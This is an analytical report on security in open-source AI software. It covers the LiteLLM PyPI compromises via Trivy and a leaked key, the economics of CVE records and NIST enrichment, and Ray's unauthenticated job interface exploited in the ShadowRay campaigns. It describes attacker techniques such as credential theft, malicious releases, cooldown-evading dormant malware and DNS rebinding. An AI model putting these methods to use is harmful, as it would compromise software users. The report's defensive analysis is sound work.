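Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* differs from LiteLLM's account by tracing the attack through Trivy's GitHub action. LiteLLM's account is more likely to be right, because the company knows its own pipeline and GitHub actions don't normally run on CircleCI. Researchers cited in BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) also connected the CircleCI pipeline to Trivy. Neither of LiteLLM's March reports gives the date of the scan, so it isn't clear which malicious copy of Trivy the job ran. To compromise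 Trivy itself, the attackers needed both the February misconfiguration and the botched replacement of credentials, though some accounts stress one and some the other.

### 24 March

Most of the times below come from Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. The times of the first report and the quarantine are the time of the first upload plus the intervals that PyPI published.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
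| 10:39 | The attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI |
| 10:52 | They upload LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, opens a public issue on GitHub |
| 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report |
| 12:44 | Bots flood the issue with comments, and someone closes it from a maintainer's stolen account |
| 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| 15:27 | LiteLLM becomes available again, without the two malicious versions |
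| 16:15 | A public advisory appears |

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure of just over two and a half hours is much more believable, because a 40-minute exposure would mean the quarantine began before McMahon had opened his issue. The download counts also differ. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave an early figure of over 40,000 for "a compromised version", which may exclude the other compromised version. PyPI's later count of more than 119,000 covers both.

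McMahon found the malware because his laptop froze. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, and it started Python itself, so it kept launching new copies until the machine ran out of memory. According to Snyk, the attackers hadn't intended this. Version 1.82.7 lacked the file that caused the loop, and FutureSearch didn't add that version to its warning until 12:30. If the attackers had released only 1.82.7, they might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

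McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison (2026) recounts in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* that Claude confirmed the malicious file in a fresh download, inside an isolated container, and suggested the address for reporting it to PyPI. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) argues that developers without security training can now raise the alarm much faster. The volunteer's dilemma would predict this when checking takes less effort, though McMahon also had an unusually good reason to look because his laptop had frozen.

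### Who was affected

Few victims have publicly identified themselves. CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026) links to a TechCrunch report that Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, had confirmed a cyberattack tied to the LiteLLM compromise. The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims because it includes automated installs. However, even one installation on a server that holds many keys could do a lot of damage.

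The attackers also published malicious versions of Telnyx, a communications package, and PyPI traces those versions to the same Trivy compromise. In the Trivy malware, the makers identified themselves as TeamPCP, a known criminal group, though Aqua Security warns that this could be a false lead. According to Trend Micro, the campaign spread across five software distribution services and didn't specifically target AI. LiteLLM was still valuable to the attackers because of the keys it holds.

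Organizations with no known breach also had to spend time responding. Only a few of the Apache Software Foundation's hundreds of open-source projects used Trivy's GitHub action, but while it investigated, the foundation disabled every outside action it had allowed because of GitHub's "verified creator" badge. Its *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* warned that this might break other projects' builds.

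### One weak link in many pipelines

Projects adopted Trivy to avoid each writing their own scanner, which saved a great deal of work but meant that a single stolen token at Trivy could expose all of them. Guarding release credentials is a weakest-link task because attackers can steal them by compromising any one tool that can read them. Suppose 20 tools in a pipeline can read its publishing password, and attackers have a 1% chance of compromising each tool in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one tool leaks the password that year is 18%, compared with 2% if only two tools can read it.

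The malicious packages bypassed code review. Looking up known vulnerabilities wouldn't have helped either, because the advisory came out about three hours after the quarantine (advisory reproduced in Schaumann, 2026, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*).

Aqua Security's paying customers fared better than Trivy's free users. The company builds its commercial product in a separate system and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review, so the malicious release never got in. The delay and review were, in effect, a club good, since they protected only paying customers. The failure at the free project did cost Aqua money, including for an outside investigation, and hurt its reputation. Robert (2026), who had refused to recommend Trivy until the company explained itself fully, complains that the useful details took 13 days to arrive. But LiteLLM and its users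 had to clean up after the second attack themselves.

### What the remedies cost, and who pays

Pinning dependencies protected some users in March. LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026) credits lock files with keeping the bad release out of the company's products. LiteLLM's official container image also pinned its dependencies and was unaffected. A tag isn't a reliable pin because it can be redirected to different code, as happened with Trivy. Aqua Security advises pinning an action to its commit hash, which identifies the exact code and can't be redirected.

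Pinning takes up engineers' time because they have to move to new versions deliberately, and LiteLLM users can't put off upgrading for long. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *August Townhall Updates* that the company behind LiteLLM adds security fixes only to its last four release lines, and they recommend upgrading from any version more than a month old. A company that pins LiteLLM and never upgrades is safe from new malicious releases but misses fixes for accidental vulnerabilities.

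Keeping secrets out of scanning jobs would have blocked the route LiteLLM describes, since a scanner doesn't need a publishing password. After the attack, LiteLLM began separating its tests, scans and publishing into isolated environments. It stopped releasing new versions for about six days while it rebuilt the pipeline, brought in Google's Mandiant and another security firm, Veria Labs, and started hiring security staff. Maintainers do and fund this work, while most of the benefit goes to users. A volunteer with a small package could still take the publishing password out of the scanning job, but could hardly afford to hire security firms or staff.

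Trusted Publishing uses short-lived credentials, so it would have left no lasting PyPI password to steal. But PyPI offers it only to projects that publish from one of four supported services, and CircleCI isn't one of them. LiteLLM therefore had to move its publishing to GitHub. The change should be fairly small for a project that already publishes from GitHub.

In October, attackers got past these defenses. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool in May. Colleagues removed the file quickly but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get a GitHub token with control over all of LiteLLM's repositories. On 21 October, the attacker made LiteLLM's own pipeline build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. As at Ultralytics,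 short-lived credentials did not stop the attack, because the attacker controlled the pipeline. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that people downloaded this version about 49,000 times.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to release bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. Still, following the rule took staff time, and LiteLLM relaxed it when its staff were busiest. According to LiteLLM (2026), its release engineers spent most of that October preparing fixes for older versions, and had to publish each release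 twice because enterprise customers were getting one critical fix early.

Trivy's team and LiteLLM had each discovered a leak but failed to cancel every exposed credential. Doing so might well have prevented both attacks. Canceling them all is tedious and can break things that depend on them, but it needs no new technology.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

A three-day cooldown would have kept all three malicious LiteLLM releases away from anyone installing from PyPI, since none of them was available there for as long as three hours. Setting up a cooldown takes only a line or two of configuration. However, it also delays fixes, and LiteLLM's maintainers now assume that attacks begin as soon as a fix is released. Exempting security fixes from the cooldown helps, but labeling a release as a security fix also shows attackers where to look.

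The delay also encourages free riding, because it works only if other people install or inspect the release in the meantime. If early installers are the ones who discover attacks, each user has an incentive to wait a little longer than everyone else.

The March figures give a rough idea of when this would become a problem. At the average download rate, the malicious LiteLLM releases had about 62,000 downloads by the time someone first reported them to PyPI, 79 minutes after the first upload. If detection always takes that many downloads, and 90% of those users had been waiting, the first report would have taken 13 hours, well within a three-day cooldown. If 99% had been waiting, it would have taken five and a half days, and the cautious users would all have installed the malware on day three. On this model, a popular package can have many free riders before a cooldown stops protecting them,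 but a package with a few hundred downloads a week would not reach 62,000 in three days even if nobody waited.

The record so far only partly supports the argument that nobody has to install a release first because scanners inspect each upload without waiting for a user. Researchers were regularly scanning PyPI in March, yet the first report of the LiteLLM malware came from the user whose laptop froze. The first report about Telnyx took even longer. In October, the security company Socket published its alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), 18 minutes after PyPI had frozen the release, though Socket may have detected the malware well before it finished writing the alert.

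But scanners only have to find the malware before the cooldown ends, not before the first user installs it, and three days is a long time compared with the hours these attacks lasted. Relying on scanners seems good enough for a package as closely watched as LiteLLM. It works less well for obscure packages, where a scanner's doubtful alarm attracts less attention, and for carefully hidden code such as the xz backdoor, which went unreported for about a month.

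Attackers can also adapt to cooldowns by writing malware that does nothing for its first week. Early installers would then notice nothing, however many there were, and the users who waited would depend entirely on whoever was reading the code to catch it.

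## CVE records: how a flaw becomes public information

When somebody reading the code finds a flaw, other users benefit only if they hear about it, and many do through a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE program under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Other organizations can become CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which assign CVE numbers and publish records within an agreed scope.

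### One LangChain flaw, from report to alert

In late 2025, a researcher at the security company Cyata found a flaw in langchain-core, the central package of the agent framework LangChain. LangChain can save its objects as text, marked with the label "lc". It didn't neutralize this label in text from a user or a model, so an attacker might pass off that text as one of LangChain's own objects and steal secret keys. Cyata (2025) reports that the flaw had gone unnoticed for two and a half years, in a framework with about 98 million downloads a month.

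The researcher reported it privately on 4 December through Huntr, a site that runs bounty programs, and the maintainers acknowledged the report the next day. LangChain paid a $4,000 bounty. It had never paid more than $125 before, so researchers could not have counted on a reward that would cover much skilled work. Cyata sells security products for AI agents and advertises them in its write-up, so the publicity was probably worth more to it than the bounty.

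LangChain's maintainers wrote a fix and an advisory, a notice that explains a flaw and lists the affected versions. GitHub, acting as the CNA, reserved a CVE number late on 22 December and published the record about 23 hours later, according to the copy in GCVE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). vLLM also publishes its advisories through the GitHub system that receives its private reports. This should save a project from learning the CVE program's procedures.

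Two US agencies then worked on the record. Within 16 hours, CISA had added that a demonstration of the attack was public and that attackers could automate it. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had copied the record 28 minutes after publication. Poireault (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that the copying is automatic and that analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected versions, a process called enrichment. On 29 December, the NVD still listed its analysis of the LangChain flaw as under way.

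Other databases match CVE records to the packages people install. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the flaw under langchain-core on PyPI. If a company's lock file contains langchain-core 1.2.4, a dependency scanner can raise an alert because version 1.2.5 fixed the flaw. An engineer then has to decide what to do. LangChain's advisory lists 12 ordinary uses of the software that could expose a company, and Cyata advises upgrading rather than trying to rule them all out.

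| Step | Who did the work | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reporting the flaw | A Cyata researcher | Cyata, less LangChain's $4,000 bounty |
| Writing the fix and advisory | LangChain's maintainers | LangChain |
| Assigning the number and publishing the record | GitHub | GitHub, with the US government funding the central system |
| Enriching the record | CISA and NIST | The US government |
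| Matching the record to packages | GitLab and other databases | The companies that run them |
| Upgrading | Users' engineers | Each user |

Users pay directly only for the last step. If each of a thousand companies had needed to find this flaw on its own, most would still have it in their software.

### What the codes let a tool do

A scanner can't do much with a paragraph of English, so a good record also includes three standard codes.

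CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. The LangChain flaw scored 9.3 because an attacker could exploit it over a network, without logging in or tricking anyone into clicking, and expose a lot of confidential data. A tool can use the score to show engineers the most severe flaws first. But the score doesn't measure how likely an attack is. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. For a vLLM flaw disclosed in November 2025, that estimate was 0.09% the following May, according to GCVE (2025).

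CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies the type of mistake behind a flaw. The LangChain flaw is CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", the same kind of mistake as loading an untrusted pickle file. CWE codes let tools group similar flaws and let companies see when their developers keep making the same error.

CPE, or Common Platform Enumeration, gives each product a standard name so that a tool can compare a CVE record with a company's list of software. If the name is missing or wrong, the tool may not alert anyone. GitHub's original record named the affected product as "langchain", but the flaw was in langchain-core, a separate package with its own version numbers. Someone later supplied the right CPE, which appears in *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database that Google runs.

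That entry has a different problem. It lists every release label in LangChain's code repository from the period when the flaw was present. The repository holds dozens of packages, so the list includes more than 30 besides langchain-core. It also includes langchain-core 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7, which contain the fix, probably because the software that built the list mistook a later release of the langchain package for the fix. A scanner that relied on this list would raise many false alarms, while one that used GitLab's entry would look for the right package.

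### Why some flaws never get a record

A public record helps every user, but the project's maintainers do much of the work. They have to identify the affected versions, write the advisory and answer users whose scanners flag the flaw. Publishing records can also embarrass a project, because one that carefully documents 30 flaws may look less safe than one that documents none.

Maintainers can avoid this process with a silent fix, correcting the flaw in an ordinary release without mentioning security. Other flaws go unrecorded because nobody requests a CVE number, or because the developers deny that the behavior is a flaw, as Ray's developers did.

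Fixing a flaw without publishing an advisory hides the danger from users more effectively than from a determined attacker, who can work back from the corrected public code. This weakens the best argument for a silent fix, which is that attackers read advisories too. A silent fix also stops updating tools from exempting the release from a cooldown.

People who find flaws usually want them recorded, because a CVE number is proof of their work. This is one of Olson's selective incentives, so flaws found by outsiders are probably more likely to get a record than those a maintainer notices alone. AI tools complicate credit by making it easier for several people to find the same flaw. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board discussed credit and duplicate findings in August, along with a pilot that covers AI researchers as CNAs.

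Nobody seems to have counted the silent fixes in AI projects. Counting them would be hard, because someone would have to recognize the security fixes among thousands of ordinary changes.

### How long flaws in AI dependencies stay hidden

Evidence is better for flaws that did become public. Liu and colleagues traced 890 vulnerabilities in the packages that open-source language models use. A median of 56.2 months passed between the release of the first affected version and disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Part of the gap may arise because a later study can include flaws that took longer to surface.

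Projects fixed 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure and 28% afterwards. The remaining 3.1%, or about 28 flaws, had no fix. The median wait for flaws fixed after disclosure was 25 days overall and 15 days for critical ones.

The 68.9% is mostly good news, since users who read about a flaw could install a fix the same day. The figure leaves out flaws that were fixed but never disclosed, and some of the flaws it includes may have been fixed quietly long before anyone warned users. It also depends on when the security company Snyk listed each flaw in its database, so a delay at Snyk could make it look as if developers had fixed a flaw before disclosure.

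TensorFlow dominates the data, accounting for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021, the peak year. Together with Django, a tool for building websites, and Ansible, which configures servers, it accounted for 71% of all vulnerabilities in the dataset. Liu and colleagues found that projects were more likely to fix low-severity flaws only after disclosure, and suggest that developers see them as less threatening. But a single TensorFlow release fixed 117 of the roughly 156 low-severity flaws, so the pattern may reflect that release more than developers' general behavior.

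The flaws that were never fixed were in less popular projects, with a median of about 13,000 GitHub stars, compared with 63,000 for projects that fixed theirs. This fits the worry that large companies look after the central AI projects and leave the small packages to others. Still, 13,000 stars is a lot, and obscure packages may have flaws that nobody has looked for.

Disclosure dates in official CVE records aren't always reliable. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that in 2027 MITRE plans to retire the old system responsible. The errors are in records MITRE publishes itself, so they shouldn't affect the LangChain dates, which came from GitHub.

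### NIST stops enriching everything

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every CVE record. It fell badly behind in early 2024. *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) attributes this to staffing problems and delays in renewing a contract. NIST (2026) says it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier.

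On 15 April, NIST announced that it would give priority to three groups of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists them:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which attackers have already used
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as defined under a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity

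The NVD still lists all other records but marks them "Not Scheduled". NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into that category. NIST no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. It reanalyzes a changed record only if the change materially affects the enrichment.

NIST probably could not have carried on as before. A Cisco engineer cited by Infosecurity Magazine counted 48,171 new CVEs in 2025, and NIST's record output of enriched records that year was equivalent to only 87% of them. The gap has since widened, partly because AI helps people find more flaws. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 CVEs for 2026, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the count had passed that forecast by mid-November. At its 2025 pace, NIST could enrich about 42% of 100,000 records. According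 to *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026), the two biggest problems for any vulnerability database are the time that analysis takes and the fact that the work never ends and keeps getting more time-consuming.

### What has gone unenriched

Bos examined the 13,441 valid records published in the first two months of the new policy:

| Outcome by mid-June 2026 | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not scheduled for enrichment | 5,099 | 38% |
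| Selected but not yet analyzed | 1,583 | 12% |
| Analyzed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |

Only 2,645 records, about 20%, had a severity score from NIST, though many of the others had one from their CNA. Bos objects that CNAs vary in skill and may be biased. Bos also objects that FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, tells providers to use NIST's scores. A project's own developers may also prefer a low score, though LangChain's flaw got a 9.3.

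Bos's company sells enrichment, so it benefits if readers think NIST's version is inadequate. But the counts seem credible because anyone can check them against public data. The same post also reports that NIST's median time to analyze a record fell from more than ten days in January to less than two in June. Bos points out that the June figure is too favorable because it leaves out records that were still waiting for analysis.

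Skipping records saves NIST money but may cost everyone else more. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to enrich one record, the 5,099 unscheduled records would have taken about 1,700 hours, or five full-time analysts over the two months. If a hundred companies each did all that work, they would need 500 analysts. No company uses all the affected software, so the actual duplication would be smaller. Companies can also buy enrichment from a firm like Bos's, but this turns a public good into a club good, available only to those who can afford it.

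### Do AI libraries qualify?

Nobody seems to have published a test of AI libraries against NIST's criteria. Before the change, the NVD finished analyzing the November 2025 vLLM flaw within two weeks, but that shows little about how it would treat the next vLLM flaw.

The list of exploited flaws helps only after an attack. Federal use is a more promising route for well-known projects such as PyTorch, since some agency probably runs them. It is less promising for a small package that arrives as a dependency of a dependency, because an agency may not know it has the package. The executive order on critical software doesn't exclude vLLM or LangChain, but it predates both and wasn't written with serving engines or agent frameworks in mind.

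Users can email NIST to request that it enrich a particular record, and everyone benefits if NIST agrees. This is another volunteer's dilemma, though a mild one, because sending an email takes so little effort. NIST promises only to schedule the work as resources allow.

AI libraries on PyPI may need the NVD less than most software. GitHub had already given the LangChain flaw a severity score and a CWE code, and a scanner can match it by the package's PyPI name without using CPE. The cutback will probably do more harm to companies whose tools depend on CPE and to anyone using software that doesn't come from a public registry.

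The CVE program could make up for some of the loss by getting better records from CNAs. CISA published a plan for this in September 2026. In Starks (2026), *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objects that the plan does nothing about the "huge and growing percentage" of new records that lack a machine-readable software identifier. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck says the program could already measure many of the plan's proposed indicators of success but doesn't publish the results. CISA also adds details to records itself through a project called Vulnrichment, and wants to authorize more organizations to do the same. That would spread the work, but each new organization would need its own reason to contribute.

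### The night the funding nearly ran out

On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that federal funding for the CVE program would lapse the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract late that night. The contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension ran for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) cites people close to the matter who said the program's budget had been left undecided until the last minute in the past.

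A lapse would have immediately made it harder to learn about new flaws. Companies would have had to watch many separate sources, and would probably have left some dangerous software in use for longer. The lapse wouldn't have erased the existing records, which many other databases copy.

The United States has paid for the CVE program while everyone else has used it free, so the world's software users have been what Olson called a privileged group. This solves the free-rider problem as long as the United States keeps paying. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program*, an industry statement, acknowledges how heavily the program relies on American money and oversight.

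The CVE program's funding now looks safer. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract so that it no longer faces the same looming expiration. Unnamed sources said the program appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Firmer evidence comes from the minutes of the CVE board's meeting of 21 January 2026, quoted in CSO (2026), which include a promise of "no funding cliff in March" and a statement that plans extended well beyond it.

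The CVE program's protected budget line is still part of one country's budget. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal to write CISA's role in the program into law as part of the 2027 defense package. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

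### Backup or fragmentation?

The scare prompted several alternatives. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes two that appeared within a day: the CVE Foundation, a proposed non-profit that would take over MITRE's work, and GCVE, a decentralized numbering system from Luxembourg's computer incident response center. The European Union also has its own vulnerability database, but it is built on CVE numbers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

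Brian Behlendorf, a veteran open-source developer, argued for redundancy on a security mailing list the day after the scare. In *CVE program averts swift end*, Behlendorf (2025) doubted that anyone could take American funding for granted again and compared the remedy to RAID, which stores data across several disks so that it survives when one fails. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, saw a danger in the rush of alternatives and told Lyons, a reporter at The Register, that competing standards work against the purpose of CVE, which is to have one reference for each flaw.

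Both of them have a point, because copying records and issuing numbers are different jobs. Extra copies do little harm. The LangChain flaw already has several identifiers, including GitHub's own and one in OSV's *CGA-wcmm-fjmr-cpp2* (2026), a downstream advisory from January. Tools can handle the extra identifiers because the advisory links back to the CVE number.

Independent numbering is riskier. If three organizations each number the same flaw and don't link their numbers, a company could get three alerts for one problem, install the fix, and close only the alert whose number appears in the release notes. GCVE reduces this risk by building on existing CVE numbers, so CVE-2025-68664 becomes GCVE-0-2025-68664. But it can't guarantee that two organizations will notice when they have both numbered the same new flaw.

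A backup that can issue numbers in an emergency and link them to CVE records later would provide most of the resilience with little fragmentation. The Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* similarly argues that regional systems should work together through a shared, neutral layer, and warns that rival systems split by jurisdiction would help attackers.

Agreeing on who should pay is harder. CISA opposes privatizing the program because a private owner might put shareholders ahead of national security, though Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025) reports that the agency was considering more diverse funding. The Institute for Security and Technology wants other governments to contribute money and staff to a global successor. With several funders, the program could survive one country's budget cut, but each government would have more reason to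 hope that the others would pay. Still, unlike the thousand firms in the audit example, governments are few enough to notice who hasn't contributed.

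## Ray and the dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

Even a well-funded CVE program can't make people act on a record when the software's developers say there is nothing to fix. This happened with Ray, a system that distributes AI work across many machines. In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws to Anyscale, which maintained Ray at the time. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, let anyone who could reach Ray over a network run code on it.

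### Running other people's code by design

A Ray cluster is a group of machines that share work. Users send it jobs through the same network port as its dashboard, and a job can be any program. Ray didn't require a password, so anyone who could connect to that port could run commands on the machines, read their files and use their processors. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that the lack of authentication (a check on who is sending each request) was neither a vulnerability nor even a bug, because Ray is meant to run the code people submit. A security boundary separates the people a program trusts from everyone else. Anyscale drew Ray's boundary around the whole cluster, which left users to keep outsiders away with a firewall or a private network. It also feared that users would rely too much on a login and neglect their networks.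 But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release.

### What "disputed" does to a record

MITRE, which had assigned the CVE number, marked the record as disputed and added Anyscale's position that the report was "irrelevant". Under the CVE Program's dispute policy (2022), anyone who thinks a record is wrong sends their reasons to the CNA responsible for it. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and normally five more to decide. Either side can appeal, ultimately to a council whose decisions are final. If nobody can prove either view, the record can stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The tag means only that people disagree about the record, which keeps its number and severity score.

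runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) found that only 120 of the 40,480 CVE records with 2025 numbers, or 0.3%, were disputed. A scanner company therefore loses little by hiding all disputed records, and probably spares its customers some false alarms. According to Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, many scanners ignored disputed records, and the OSV database didn't contain the Ray flaw in early 2024. Security teams that relied on these tools had no warning of the flaw.

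Other databases were slow to catch up. GitHub had an advisory in November 2023 but didn't review it until September 2025, according to OSV's copy, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023). That advisory covers every release up to 2.49.2. OSV's separate entry based on the CVE record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a scanner relying on it alone would miss dozens of affected releases.

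Even a perfect list of versions would have been of limited help, because there was no fixed version to recommend and the danger depended on the network around Ray, which a dependency scanner doesn't check. A scanner would raise the same alert for a cluster behind a good firewall as for one open to the internet. Someone had to test whether outsiders could connect. Anyscale released a tool for this in March 2024, a day after Oligo made the first attacks public, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*.

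The CVE Program hasn't settled what to do with records that stay disputed indefinitely. Minutes of a CVE Program board meeting record the problem and a suggestion that several organizations share responsibility for resolving disputes.

### The attacks of 2023 to 2024

Ray's dashboard shows a cluster's job history, so Oligo's researchers could read the commands that attackers had run on exposed clusters. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners and copied password files. The clusters also held working credentials for databases, OpenAI accounts and the payment service Stripe. The earliest attack command that Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, about 12 weeks before the CVE record was published, so keeping the flaw secret would not have protected that cluster.

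The number of victims is less clear. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in hundreds of clusters, but told TechTarget that it had seen around 500 exposed internet addresses. Both figures could be right, since one address may lead to a cluster of many machines. Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. This is weak evidence about people who ran the free version themselves, because Anyscale manages authentication for its customers. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) also lists the campaign, but it relies on Oligo's research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

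### The attacks of November 2025

*ShadowRay 2.0*, by two Oligo researchers (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), describes a second campaign by different attackers, who called themselves IronErn440. They sent jobs through the same open port, then used Ray's own scheduling features to run their malware on every machine in a cluster. They aimed to take about 60% of a cluster's processors so the theft would be harder to notice, and they shut down rival criminals' mining programs. Infected machines checked the code-hosting site GitLab every 15 minutes for new instructions. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but they were operating from GitHub by 10 November.

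The evidence that this campaign happened is strong. The researchers saw the attackers' job histories and open connections to victims' machines, and watched the attackers edit their malware on GitLab. The claim that the campaign may have started in September 2024 is more tentative.

Lumelsky and Elbaz found 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, a figure that people sometimes misquote as the number the attackers compromised. They confirmed that only "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, without saying how many, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The description of a June 2026 conference talk, published by the security non-profit OWASP (2026), also calls the 230,000 servers exposed.

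How fast exposure grew is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the earlier number at a few thousand but also call the increase tenfold, which would imply that the earlier number was more than 20,000. Either way, many users were ignoring Anyscale's advice or had never seen it.

### Authentication arrives, switched off

Two years after Anyscale's promise, Ray got built-in authentication. Every machine in a cluster and every user who connects to it needs the same token, which works like a shared password. Saglam (2025) wrote in Anyscale's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that authentication would at first be "opt-out", but users had to turn it on.

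The security company VulnCheck considered this default a vulnerability in itself and published CVE-2025-34351 the day the feature was released. Six days later, it withdrew the record at MITRE's request. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the record was withdrawn because the default wasn't a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and because the record conflicted with the 2023 one. GitHub's advisory about the default stayed up, with a severity score of 9.3.

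The default has since begun to change. Ray's documentation from mid-November 2026 and its development version set out these stages:

| Ray version | Built-in authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None |
| From 2.52.0 (November 2025) | Available, but off by default |
| From 2.59 | On by default for local clusters, with an exception |
| From 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

The exception in 2.59 is that a user who starts a cluster from the command line without having created a token gets an open cluster and a warning. From 2.61, the same command fails until the user creates a token. Users can still turn authentication off. Tokens never expire, and an eavesdropper can read them if the connection isn't encrypted, so Anyscale was right that a login doesn't replace a secure network.

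### An attack through the browser

Some developers who followed Anyscale's advice and kept Ray on their own laptops were still vulnerable. A browser normally stops one website from controlling programs at another address, but a malicious site can use DNS rebinding to make the browser treat the developer's own machine as part of that site. Ray tried to block browsers by rejecting requests labeled "Mozilla", but Firefox and Safari let a site's code change the label. A malicious page opened in either browser could therefore run commands on the developer's laptop without the developer clicking anything.

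This flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affects Ray versions before 2.52.0. Saglam (2026) reports in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam doesn't say how many victims there were.

Anyscale accepted this one as a vulnerability. That fits its earlier position, because a random website is outside the boundary. But the case also shows that keeping a network closed is harder than it sounds. Saglam notes that a token would have stopped the attack, since the malicious site couldn't read or guess it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes how, even after the browser attack was fixed, a web page could still delete jobs on some clusters until version 2.54.0.

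### Who should have done the work?

Without a published boundary, a researcher could report every way to misuse Ray in a setting it wasn't built for, and maintainers would have to defend against all of them. A boundary also makes reports easier to judge, as CVE-2025-62593 shows. Unnecessary CVE records also waste other people's time. In *a CVE dispute*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, points out that each record creates work for security teams all over the world, but very little for the project itself.

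Insecure defaults also place a burden on users that hardly affects the project. Thousands of users have to discover the same danger and guard against it separately, and many are experts in AI rather than security. Oligo reported that industry experts it consulted hadn't known about Ray's job interface. It also found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on clusters, encouraged users to make the dashboard available on all of a machine's network connections. A firewall that blocks the port would still keep the cluster off the internet, but the recommendation is odd for software that depends on isolation.

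Suppose 10,000 organizations run Ray, and each could put its own login in front of it for $800, the cost of a day's work. Together they would spend $8 million. If building authentication into Ray cost $1.5 million and each organization then spent $100 distributing tokens, the total would be $2.5 million. With these numbers, building authentication into Ray is cheaper once more than about 2,100 organizations use it. It also protects people who would never have thought to add a login.

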